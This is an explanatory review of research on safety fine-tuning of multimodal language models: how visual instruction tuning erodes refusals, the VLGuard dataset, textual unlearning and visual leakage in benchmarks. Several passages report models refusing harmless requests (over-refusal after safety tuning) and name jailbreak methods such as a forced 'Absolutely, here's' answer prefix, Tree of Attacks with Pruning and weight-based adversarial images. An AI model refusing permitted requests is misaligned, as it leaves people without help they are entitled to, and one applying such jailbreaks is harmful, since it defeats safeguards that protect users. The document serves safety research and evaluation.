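# Safety Fine-Tuning of Multimodal Models: Safety Datasets, Preference Data and Refusal Training

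## What is safety fine-tuning, and why do multimodal models need it?

Safety fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights so that it declines harmful requests and still answers harmless ones. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, audio or video as input, so a request can be harmful because of its text, its image, or only the combination of the two. For example, "How do I make this at home?" is harmless with a photograph of bread but dangerous with a photograph of a pipe bomb.

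Developers can also keep a model safe without changing its weights, by filtering its inputs and outputs, writing rules into its system prompt, or shifting its internal activations while it runs. Fine-tuning puts the safety policy into the weights, so anyone who downloads an open model also gets the policy.

Multimodal models need safety fine-tuning because of how developers build them. Developers usually take a language model already trained to refuse harmful requests, connect it to an image encoder and train the combination on picture tasks. In 2024 three research groups compared finished multimodal models with the language models inside them, and all three found that the multimodal versions more often gave harmful answers or failed to refuse. Two of the groups found this even for requests with no image attached.

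### How a multimodal model is built

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes the common design of a multimodal model as a vision encoder, a projection module (projector) and a language model. The encoder turns a picture into feature vectors. The projector converts those vectors into the space in which the language model represents tokens, the word fragments it processes and generates. The language model then processes the converted picture and the typed request as one sequence and generates an answer token by token.

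Much of the later safety research builds on LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and its language model is Vicuna, an open chat model. The encoder $g$ turns an image $X_v$ into features $Z_v = g(X_v)$. The projector, which is a single matrix $W$ in this first version, then turns those features into visual tokens $H_v = W Z_v$.

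Visual instruction tuning trains these parts to work together. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. In the second, they trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 machine-written conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about images. They kept the encoder frozen in both stages. The second stage matters for safety because it changes the same weights that produce the language model's refusals.

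LLaVA-1.5, the version used in most of the comparisons below, follows the same plan with a two-layer network as projector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the 665,000 samples in the model's second training stage. About 70% are captions, questions about images, and descriptions or locations of image regions. Many of the questions include an instruction to answer in a single word or phrase. The rest are longer conversations about images and 40,000 text-only chats from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. None of the listed datasets has safety as its purpose.

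### The training loss, and LoRA

Both stages use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. For an answer of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the model with weights $\theta$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\left(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct},<i}, X_{a,<i}\right),$$

where $X_{\text{instruct},<i}$ and $X_{a,<i}$ are the instructions and the answer tokens that come before position $i$. Only answer tokens count toward the loss. It falls as the model gives each correct next token a higher probability.

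Safety SFT uses the same formula with different data. Where the given answer is a refusal, the model learns to refuse. The formula also shows how a model can lose safety behavior unnoticed. If nearly all of the 665,000 answers comply with the request, few if any terms in the sum preserve the model's earlier refusals, which survive only to the extent that the updates leave them unchanged.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer resources than updating every weight. The method freezes the original weight matrix $\theta_0$, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to $\theta_0$, so that $\theta = \theta_0 + \theta_B\theta_A$ in the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026). Developers can merge the product into the original matrix after training, so the adapted model runs as fast as before. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cuts the number of trainable weights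 by a factor of up to 10,000.

### How researchers measure safety

A model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. D'Incà and colleagues formalize this with a function $g$ that equals 1 when a response is a refusal and 0 otherwise. An ideal model has an average $g$ of 1 on unsafe requests and 0 on safe ones. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, so lower is safer. Researchers need to measure over-refusal as well as ASR, because a model that refused every request would have an ASR of 0 but be useless.

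Studies differ in how they judge whether a model has answered a harmful request, and the choice affects the results considerably. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, counted only responses marked unsafe by Llama-Guard 3, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, labelled responses by hand and kept a separate category for those that were neither refusals nor harmful. For example, a model asked how to screen job candidates by race may reply with advice against discrimination, which phrase matching counts as a successful attack.

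Six tests recur in this literature:

- AdvBench consists of 500 harmful text instructions on topics such as discrimination and cybercrime.
- XSTest mixes 200 unsafe text requests with 250 harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.
- FigStep takes 500 harmful questions and renders them as images of text.
- MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with images related to their subject.
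- SIUO ("Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output") combines a harmless image with a harmless text so that the two together call for a dangerous answer.
- MOSSBench measures over-refusal, with harmless requests whose image or wording may look alarming.

### What visual instruction tuning does to inherited safety

Before building the safety dataset VLGuard, Zong and colleagues sent the same text, without images, to base language models and to the language models inside the multimodal models built from them. Any difference in the responses therefore comes from the visual training. They compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, and MiniGPT-v2, another open model from 2023, with Llama2-7B-Chat. In a second AdvBench run, they added an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's", a simple and effective jailbreak. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse.

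| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (base) | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-7B, flagged data removed | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 | 83.06 |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA, flagged data removed | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 | 88.0 |
| Vicuna-13B (base) | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
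| LLaVA-13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-13B, flagged data removed | 1.73 | 63.46 | 6.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat (base) | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 (LoRA) | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

Every multimodal model answered more harmful requests than the language model it was built on. LLaVA-7B answered 26.5% of unsafe XSTest requests (53 of 200), compared with 9.5% (19 of 200) for Vicuna-7B. For the 13-billion-parameter pair, the number rose from 11 to 20. That difference is too small to rely on alone, but the gap between the same two models was much wider under the suffix attack. On plain AdvBench requests, the largest increase was from Llama2-7B-Chat, which refused every request, to MiniGPT-v2, which answered 19.04%.

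Llama2-7B-Chat was also safer than Vicuna-7B to begin with. Its developers had refined it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas Vicuna had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. The suffix attack already succeeded against Vicuna-7B in 69.42% of cases before the model was trained on any images. The safety a multimodal model inherits depends first on how safe its language model was.

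The training data was part of the cause. Llama-Guard flagged 247 of LLaVA's 665,000 training samples as unsafe, about one in 2,700, including sexually explicit material, insults to religions and jailbreak prompts. Zong and colleagues expected that the classifier had missed others. When they retrained the models without the flagged samples, LLaVA-7B still answered 22.5% of unsafe XSTest requests, which reversed 4 points of the 17-point increase over its base model. The 13B model's rate came within a point of its base model's on XSTest but stayed well above it under the suffix attack.

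The LoRA versions of LLaVA were less safe than the fully tuned ones, even though LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data and so picks up the few harmful samples faster. The retrained 7B models are consistent with this, since the LoRA and full versions score about the same once the flagged samples are removed. MiniGPT-v2 also used LoRA, so its steep rise on AdvBench may be partly due to LoRA as well as to the visual training, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

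Lee and colleagues tested the role of harmful data more severely. They screened LLaVA's training sets for both stages with Llama-Guard 3 and ran the images through a detector for explicit content, removed every sample that either tool flagged, and then trained a LLaVA-style model on Llama-2-Chat 7B. Its average ASR on two text-only tests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Filters miss things, but a rise of that size after two rounds of screening makes it hard to blame the data for most of the loss. The visual training does most of the damage even when its content is innocent. (Text-only models can lose safety in a similar way when users fine-tune them after release.)

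The third study used human judgement instead of phrase lists and classifiers. Pantazopoulos and colleagues asked three pairs of models 40 questions from eight prohibited scenarios, with and without jailbreak prompts, and gave the multimodal models either a relevant image or a blank white one. All three multimodal models produced more harmful answers than their base models. LLaVA-1.5 13B exceeded Vicuna by 27.5% with jailbreak prompts and 6% without. The question set is small, and the researchers labelled the 1,800 responses themselves, with only moderate agreement where they checked it (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674). Still, the increase also appeared in two pairs from outside the LLaVA family, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with their base models.

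Pantazopoulos and colleagues interpret the result as forgetting. In their view, refusing malicious prompts is a task like any other, and a model loses it when later training doesn't include it. Lee and colleagues looked for the layers where this happens. They gave harmful questions to Llama-2-Chat and its multimodal version and compared the internal states layer by layer. In layers 6 to 14, which earlier work on text models had linked to recognizing malicious requests, the cosine similarity fell to about 0.5. Later layers had changed even more, so the similarity alone proves little. Freezing groups of layers during visual training gave stronger evidence. With layers 6 to 14 frozen, the text-only ASR was 41.3%, compared with 58.6% when nothing was frozen. Freezing the layers below or above them instead raised the ASR slightly. This suggests that layers 6 to 14 matter for refusal, but the model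 still failed on about four in ten requests even with them frozen, so it kept only a fraction of its original safety.

### Lost safety, or a general tendency to comply?

The last column of the table does not fully fit the explanation that visual training makes models forget safety. Vicuna-7B answered 74.0% of the harmless XSTest requests, and LLaVA-7B answered 91.2%. Visual training raised the answer rate by about 17 points for both harmless and unsafe requests, so the gap between the two rates hardly changed. In the other two model pairs, the gap widened. If the models had lost the ability to distinguish harmless requests from unsafe ones, the gap would have narrowed. On this test, the change looks more like a greater willingness to comply with any request, which also reduced Vicuna's over-refusal.

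Rescoring with Llama-Guard shrinks the measured harm further. By that measure, 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's XSTest responses were unsafe, compared with 11.0% of LLaVA-7B's, and the rate was 1.0% for both 13B models. LLaVA evidently gave harmless replies to many of the requests that phrase matching counted as answered. But Llama-Guard misses some harmful responses. Zong and colleagues found that it rated a fake product review, which LLaVA-13B had written on request, as safe, so they kept phrase matching as their main measure.

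A general increase in compliance does not fully explain why visual training weakens safety. When Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with Vicuna-7B as the base, refusals of harmless XSTest requests barely changed, from 27.3% to 25.3%, while the text-only attack success rate (ASR) rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. Zong and colleagues' figures imply that harmless refusals fell from 26.0% to 8.8% for nearly the same pair of models. The two groups' results are close for Vicuna but differ for its multimodal version, perhaps because they prompted the models and scored refusals differently. Their results on other abilities also differ. Zong and colleagues measured a drop from 48.55% for Vicuna-7B to 36.52% for LLaVA-7B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Lee and colleagues found that Llama-2-Chat averaged 51.4% on seven language benchmarks both before and after visual training. Together,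 these results suggest that visual training makes models more compliant in general and also weakens their resistance to deliberate attacks, with the balance between the two effects depending on the base model and the test.

### How current open models get their safety

These measurements describe models released in 2023 and 2024, so LLaVA-7B's 26.5% is not an estimate of the rate for current systems. The way open models acquire their safety seems to have changed less. D'Incà and colleagues wrote in 2026 that multimodal models still typically inherit safety from their language model and receive little multimodal safety training, because unsafe images paired with requests are much harder to collect than unsafe text. They state this as a premise and did not survey developers' training recipes, so it may not hold for every model.

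The experiments by D'Incà and colleagues on Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B fit the premise. From text prompts alone, they computed a "refusal direction", the average difference in internal activations between harmful prompts that a model refuses and harmless ones that it accepts. Strengthening the activations along that direction made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones in the vast majority of layers, so a refusal signal learned from text carries over to images, though imperfectly. In Gemma 3, the activations for both safe and unsafe images lay close to the refusal direction even before steering, and steering at one layer made the model reject 96.4% of the safe images. After correcting for this offset, they report a 59.4% gain in refusals of video jailbreaks on Qwen3-VL without any retraining, which suggests that the model already had a capacity to refuse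 that it was not fully using.

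## How does fine-tuning on a small safety dataset work?

Developers can give a multimodal model the safety training it lacks by collecting harmful requests about images, writing a refusal for each, and training the model on them with the SFT loss described above. Zong and colleagues did this in 2024 with VLGuard, which they describe as the first public safety dataset for models that read images. It has 2,000 training images and about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs. Training LLaVA-7B on these pairs and 5,000 ordinary samples took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs, and the share of FigStep attacks that the model answered fell from 90.4% to 0%. The tuned model also refused more harmless requests than before, and the size of this increase depended heavily on the ordinary samples.

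### Building the dataset

The images come from five existing collections. Nearly half of the training images (900) are Flickr photographs from Privacy Alert, a dataset that labels pictures as fit or unfit to be public. Another 600 are memes, 300 show objects such as weapons, blood and cigarettes, and 200 are clickbait or deceptive advertisements. The harmful content falls into four categories: privacy, risky behavior (which includes violence, sexual content and medical or legal advice), deception, and discrimination.

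GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4, did all the labelling and writing, with the same prompt for every image. It first classified the image as harmful or safe. For a harmful image, it assigned a category, wrote one instruction about the image, and refused it with an explanation. For a safe image, it wrote and answered an ordinary question about the picture, and also wrote and refused a request that OpenAI's usage policy forbids.

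This gives 3,023 pairs, one for each of the 977 harmful images and two for each of the 1,023 safe images. An appendix table swaps the two image counts, which would make 2,977 pairs. Each image has exactly one refusal, so about two-thirds of the answers in VLGuard are refusals. They average roughly 50 to 95 words, longer than stock phrases, because each includes a reason.

The labels depend on GPT-4V's judgement. One of the researchers classified 100 samples without seeing the labels and agreed with 81 of them. The researcher judged 11 of the 50 samples labelled safe to be unsafe, and 8 of the 50 labelled unsafe to be safe. A model trained on VLGuard therefore learns GPT-4V's interpretation of one company's usage policy, including some debatable cases. For example, the tuned LLaVA-7B declined to recommend the supplements in an advertisement on the grounds that this would be personal medical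 advice.

### What each kind of pair teaches

One of the safe images shows a woman watching a musician. In one pair, the image comes with an ordinary question about what her expression suggests, and the answer is that she seems interested. In the other, it comes with an unsafe instruction to give personal details about the people in the picture, and the answer is a refusal. Because the image is the same in both pairs, the model can lower its loss on both only by using the instruction to predict which answer comes next.

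Harmful images in the dataset, by contrast, come only with instructions that the model should refuse. One example pairs an advertisement for a cure for ringing ears with an instruction to follow its advice and a refusal that explains the danger of unverified medical claims. A model can therefore lower its loss on these examples by refusing every instruction about a harmful image.

Zong and colleagues give an example of the result. When asked what a photograph was about, the original MiniGPT-v2 described a woman in a brown dress and sunglasses by a window. The tuned model refused on the grounds that the image contained "sexually explicit content". The photograph is in the unsafe part of the test set, so the refusal counts as a success.

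VLGuard has no examples designed to pair the same instruction with one image that makes it harmless and another that makes it dangerous, like the bread and the pipe bomb in the earlier example. A model could therefore learn the whole dataset without learning to combine image and text to tell such cases apart, and later researchers found shortcuts of this kind in tuned models.

### Post-hoc and mixed tuning

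Post-hoc tuning starts from a finished model. Zong and colleagues combined VLGuard with 5,000 random samples from LLaVA's original training data and trained LLaVA on the combined set for three passes, or about 190 weight updates at a batch size of 128. About a quarter of the answers in this set are refusals.

Mixed tuning adds VLGuard to the full visual instruction data and repeats the whole training stage. The 2,000 safety images make up only 0.3% of LLaVA's data and 0.1% of MiniGPT-v2's. Mixed tuning suits developers building a new model because it requires the original data and a full training run, whereas post-hoc tuning needs only the finished weights and a few thousand ordinary samples.

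The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered. Lower is safer in every column except the one for harmless XSTest requests.

| Model | AdvBench, with suffix | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, harmless | FigStep | Safe image, unsafe instruction | Unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 78.27 | 26.5 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 87.46 | 72.62 |
| LLaVA-7B, post-hoc | 13.08 | 6.0 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
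| LLaVA-7B, mixed | 10.58 | 4.0 | 82.4 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-13B | 74.23 | 10.0 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 80.65 | 55.88 |
| LLaVA-13B, post-hoc | 6.15 | 2.0 | 77.2 | 0.0 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-13B, mixed | 8.46 | 0.5 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 22.50 | 16.5 | 88.8 | 93.6 | 88.17 | 87.33 |
| MiniGPT-v2, post-hoc | 4.81 | 6.0 | 81.2 | 2.0 | 5.19 | 12.37 |
| MiniGPT-v2, mixed | 5.10 | 4.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 6.27 | 10.18 |

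The last two columns come from VLGuard's own test set, where the untuned models in the table have typical results. Across ten open models, answer rates ranged from 62% to 99% for unsafe instructions on safe images and from 42% to 99% for unsafe images. After post-hoc tuning, LLaVA-7B answered only one of the 442 requests with unsafe images. But the test images come from the same five collections as the training images, and GPT-4V wrote the test requests with the same prompt it used for the training requests, so these columns mostly measure how well a model has learned VLGuard's policy.

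The other tests are better evidence of generalization. VLGuard contains no FigStep images, yet both schemes cut the FigStep rate to 2% or less in all three models. VLGuard's memes and advertisements also contain words, which may have helped. However, FigStep includes only harmful requests, so a model that refused every picture of text would also score 0%. The tuned models also refused more of the harmful requests in XSTest and AdvBench, which have no images. Transfer from text to images is much weaker, since text-only safety data did little to improve LLaVA's safety on harmful images.

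Mixed tuning did slightly better than post-hoc tuning on both halves of XSTest in all three models, but some of the gaps are only a few requests. LLaVA's LoRA versions scored close to the fully tuned ones on most tests. LoRA tuning had made LLaVA less safe when the training data contained a few harmful samples, and here LoRA tuning on a small amount of safety data made it safer just as easily.

Stronger attacks still succeeded fairly often. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacking language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. TAP succeeded against the original LLaVA-7B in 62% of cases, compared with 34% after post-hoc tuning and 20% after mixed tuning. Zong and colleagues also tried using the model's weights to compute small changes to an image that make the model produce toxic text. This attack raised the post-hoc model's rate of toxic responses from 15.2%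 to 37.9%, almost the rate of the original model without any attack (39.0%). Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run the same attack.

### What happens without ordinary data

Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on VLGuard alone to test whether the 5,000 ordinary LLaVA samples were necessary. They also tried replacing those samples with 5,000 text-only instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The first two numeric columns again show the percentage of requests answered.

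| Training data | XSTest, harmless | XSTest, unsafe | Average vision-language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA-7B) | 91.2 | 26.5 | 61.42 |
| VLGuard only | 41.6 | 0.0 | 61.57 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 LLaVA samples | 80.8 | 6.0 | 62.84 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 Alpaca samples | 81.1 | 8.5 | 61.48 |

Fine-tuning on safety data alone cut the number of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered from 228 to 104 out of 250. The model refused every unsafe request and its average vision-language score didn't fall, so it would look like the best of the four to anyone who checked only those two results.

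The average doesn't reflect the damage because few of its questions sound dangerous, and the model's new refusals fell on requests that do. The average combines ScienceQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from school science, and VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their photographs. Both scores would have dropped if the model had started refusing ordinary questions in large numbers. The harmless half of XSTest consists entirely of requests that sound dangerous, so even a modest change in which requests a model refuses affects its score there.

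Adding ordinary LLaVA samples brought the number of harmless requests answered back up to 202, but the model also answered 12 unsafe ones. Those counts come from the fully tuned model, while the 62.84 average belongs to the LoRA version, which answered 193 harmless requests and 10 unsafe ones. The Alpaca samples worked about as well, although they contain no images, so the ordinary data doesn't need to come from the model's original training set. It may work mainly by preserving the model's tendency to comply, since it lowers the share of refusals in the training data from two-thirds to a quarter.

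On XSTest, the post-hoc tuned model's 80.8% is about ten points below the original LLaVA-7B but above the 74.0% of Vicuna-7B, its base language model. Vicuna-7B also answered more of the unsafe requests, so post-hoc tuning with ordinary data left the model better than its base in both respects. The same holds for the 13B pair.

### How much data is enough, and does the training generalize?

Zong and colleagues kept the ordinary data fixed and varied the safety data from 100 to 2,000 samples. A small number was enough to stop the model from answering most plainly worded harmful requests. Adding more mainly improved resistance to the suffix attack. The model still answered most harmless XSTest requests at every sample size. This suggests that the model already had most of the ability to refuse and needed only a little fine-tuning to use it. But they tested a single 7B model, and the results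 they discuss are for text-only requests. The study doesn't establish how many samples a model needs before it reliably refuses harmful images.

The next experiment tested a category of harm that was missing from the training data. The researchers trained one model on 500 random VLGuard images and another on 500 images with no privacy samples, each with 5,000 ordinary samples added. The second model still refused every privacy-related request in the unsafe-image part of the test set. This is encouraging because no dataset can cover every kind of harm, but the experiment left out only one of four categories. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the model may have recognized the type of picture. A fairer test would have used a new source of images and included harmless questions about private-looking photographs, to check that the model wasn't refusing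 more in general.

In the human evaluation, three people compared answers from before and after tuning, without knowing which was which, on 30 samples from each part of the test set. They preferred the tuned models' answers in 77% to 93% of cases for unsafe instructions on safe images, and in 87% to 100% for unsafe images. For safe requests the rate was 42% to 55%, which Zong and colleagues take as evidence that tuning preserved helpfulness. But with 30 samples, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ±18 points, so a moderate loss of quality could have gone unnoticed. The safe requests were also ordinary questions about safe pictures, the kind on which over-refusal is least likely.

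### How researchers use VLGuard now

Zong and colleagues released VLGuard's images, its instruction data and a script that converts them to LLaVA's format, which makes the dataset easy to reuse. In 2025 and 2026 it served mostly as a baseline for newer methods. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compares its method with VLGuard and one other defense, and *DailySafe* (2026) includes VLGuard among five safety methods for Qwen3-VL-8B. Other researchers build on the data. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) trains and tests on VLGuard, and the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists a successor, Robust-VLGuard. Rong, Huang and colleagues reused VLGuard samples in *SafeGRPO* (2025) but had GPT-5 relabel them, because safety definitions differed between the datasets they were combining.

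VLGuard tuning seems to damage model performance much more in some of these later tests than it did in 2024. In *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) applied post-hoc tuning to two newer models, and FigStep attacks stopped working on both. But accuracy on a benchmark of multi-image questions fell from 62.9% to 45.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B, though only by about two points for InternVL2.5-8B. Both models also became too cautious about images, refusing 42% and 49% of safe requests that came with a blank white picture. Ding and colleagues suspect this is because many training answers begin with "I'm sorry". When they added several thousand ordinary samples to a version of VLGuard with rewritten answers, over-refusal eased but general ability did not improve, so ordinary data may not repair every kind of damage.

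The most extreme result comes from Rong and colleagues, who tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. Its refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests rose from 21% to 95%, and its average on five general benchmarks fell from 78.0 to 16.9. They attribute the benchmark drop partly to the model no longer giving answers in the expected format, so the drop overstates the loss of ability. Their training details mention no ordinary samples, and *DailySafe* describes only three passes over the VLGuard training set. If neither team added any ordinary samples, their baselines are closer to the VLGuard-only run in the ablation than to the method that Zong and colleagues recommended. Over-refusal rates from such baselines don't show how much over-refusal is unavoidable with safety SFT.

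Newer safety datasets also add ordinary data, and often use it more carefully. *HoliSafe* (2026) combines 10,215 safety samples with about 10,000 ordinary ones from LLaVA's data. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues chose harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. They trained on the base model's own answers to these harmless examples, keeping only correct answers that were not refusals, and added ordinary object-location tasks. With this mixture, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. This increase is far smaller than in the VLGuard baseline, but the two teams started from different versions of the model and trained for different harms.

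Shayegani and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse harmful requests for text answers did not teach it to refuse harmful requests to locate something in an image, which it answers with the coordinates of a box. One such request is to locate the part of a room where someone could inject drugs without staff noticing. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when they called for a text answer, but only 9.7% when they called for a box. Training only on refusals of requests for text answers lowered the refusal rate for box requests to 1.8%, while a mixture that included refusals of box requests raised it to 96.5%. VLGuard teaches refusals only for requests for text answers, so a model tuned on it would probably have the same gap.

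## Is text-only safety training enough?

Text-only safety training works well when the text of a request reveals the danger, but much less reliably when only the image does. Developers would like it to work in both cases because harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful images. In 2024, two research groups tested text-only safety training on LLaVA and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

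Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with an existing text-only safety dataset, kept the same 5,000 ordinary LLaVA samples and tuned LLaVA-7B again. The tuned model refused every plain AdvBench request and answered 8.9% under the suffix attack, compared with 13.1% for the VLGuard model. It hardly improved on FigStep attacks, where it still answered 87.0%, down from 90.4%, or on unsafe instructions about safe images, where it answered 85.13%, down from 87.46%. The rate on unsafe images fell more, from 72.62% to 56.57%. VLGuard had brought all three rates below 1%.

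Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) found in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that training LLaVA on text alone protected it against image attacks at least as well as most of the image-text training they tried, and took about a sixth of the time. They used unlearning, whereas Zong and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### How textual unlearning works

Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of some training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. In safety research, it means training a model to be less likely to produce chosen harmful content. SFT on refusals raises the probability of a refusal, whereas unlearning directly lowers the probability of the harmful answer.

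Chakraborty and colleagues combined three loss terms. Let $\ell(x, y)$ be the SFT loss for answer $y$ to request $x$. The terms are

$$\ell_{\text{harm}} = \ell(x^{\text{harm}}, y^{\text{harm}}), \qquad \ell_{\text{match}} = \ell(x^{\text{harm}}, y^{\text{refusal}}), \qquad \ell_{\text{utility}} = \mathrm{KL}\left(F_0(x^{\text{normal}}) \,\|\, F_t(x^{\text{normal}})\right),$$

and training minimises

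$$-0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{match}} + \ell_{\text{utility}}.$$

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on harmful answers, which lowers their probability. The $\ell_{\text{match}}$ term is ordinary safety SFT on refusals such as "I cannot assist with this", so the method extends SFT. The last term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions of the tuned model $F_t$ on ordinary requests have moved from those of the original model $F_0$.

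The $-0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}}$ term has no lower limit, because $\ell_{\text{harm}}$ grows without bound as the probability of a harmful answer approaches zero. The model can therefore keep reducing its total loss long after it has stopped giving harmful answers, and only the other two terms counteract this.

Chakraborty and colleagues took the harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text dataset, and the ordinary questions from TruthfulQA. They trained LoRA adapters on the language models inside LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B and froze the encoders and projectors. For comparison, they ran the same unlearning on FigStep's image-text attacks, and image-text SFT on either FigStep or JailbreakV, a larger collection of attacks from eight sources.

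The table shows the attack success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs harmless-sounding prompts with adversarial images, and miniJailbreakV is a test subset of JailbreakV. Llama Guard judged the answers on both, while three volunteers judged the FigStep answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Data | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailbreakV | FigStep | Training hours |
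|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.69 | 37.5 | 53.84 | – |
| Unlearning | Text (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 7.52 | 1.79 | 5.7 | 2.21 |
| Unlearning | Image-text (FigStep) | 28.47 | 21.03 | 4.61 | 14.71 |
| SFT | Image-text (FigStep) | 61.11 | 38.22 | 30.76 | 13.68 |
| SFT | Image-text (JailbreakV) | 7.86 | 6.79 | 16.53 | 14.26 |

Textual unlearning worked just as well on LLaVA-1.6-7B, reducing attack success rates to about 2% on both Jailbreak in Pieces and miniJailbreakV. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed at about 68%. However, the average score a reward model gave LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to TruthfulQA test questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31, and the evaluation did not test for over-refusal.

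The comparison favors text partly because PKU-SafeRLHF covers many kinds of harm, while FigStep is small and uses a single format. On Jailbreak in Pieces, SFT on the more varied JailbreakV data did about as well as textual unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether it includes images.

### What is visual leakage?

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) offered another reason in *VLSBench* why text-only training can look so good. In many image-text safety tests, the text already states the danger shown in the image, so a model can pass without using the image. They call this flaw visual safety information leakage, or visual leakage for short.

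Suppose a photograph shows bottles of bleach and ammonia, which release toxic gas when mixed. A leaky request is "How do I mix bleach and ammonia to make a stronger cleaner?" A text-trained model can refuse this without seeing the photograph. The leak-free version is "How do I mix these to make a stronger cleaner?" The same words would be harmless with a photograph of soap and water, so only the image reveals the danger.

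Hu and colleagues define leakage with a safety judge $J$ that labels an input as safe or unsafe. An unsafe pair of text $T$ and image $I$ leaks if $J(T, I) = J(T)$, meaning that the judge also labels the text alone as unsafe. They applied this definition to four existing tests, using as the judge a version of Llama Guard that reads images. On FigStep's question set, which they call SafeBench, the judge labelled 54.8% of the pairs unsafe when given both text and image, and 54.4% when given only the text. The difference was below one percentage point on all four tests.

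A judge that made little use of the images would produce the same result even without leakage, so Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement with GPT-4o. They found a gap of up to 5 points, but even by this measure, more than 90% of the unsafe pairs in each test leaked.

### Text-trained and image-trained models without leakage

VLSBench is a test of 2,241 image-text pairs built to avoid this flaw. GPT-4o wrote harmful requests and image descriptions from a list of dangerous objects and situations, and another model wrote harmful requests about existing images. GPT-4o then rewrote each request to leave out what the image would show, and discarded rewrites that were still harmful or had lost their meaning. An image generator made a picture from each description, and made a new one if a second model found that the picture didn't match. Finally, GPT-4o filtered out pairs that were mismatched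 or harmless, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand.

In the bleach example, the rewriting step would turn the leaky request into the leak-free one. The final pairs cover six categories: violence, illegal activity, self-harm, erotic content, hate and privacy.

Hu and colleagues compared text-trained and image-trained versions of LLaVA-7B on leaky tests and on VLSBench. For image-text SFT they used VLGuard, and for textual SFT they used 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless text requests to match VLGuard's size. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of responses rated safe. On VLSBench, a response counts as safe if it refuses the request or gives a suitable warning.

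| Training of LLaVA-7B | FigStep questions (leaky) | VLSafe (leaky) | VLSBench (leak-free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.61 | 25.32 | 6.60 |
| SFT, text | 96.40 | 99.64 | 13.99 |
| DPO, text | 90.60 | 98.02 | 13.99 |
| SFT, image-text | 99.20 | 95.95 | 21.26 |
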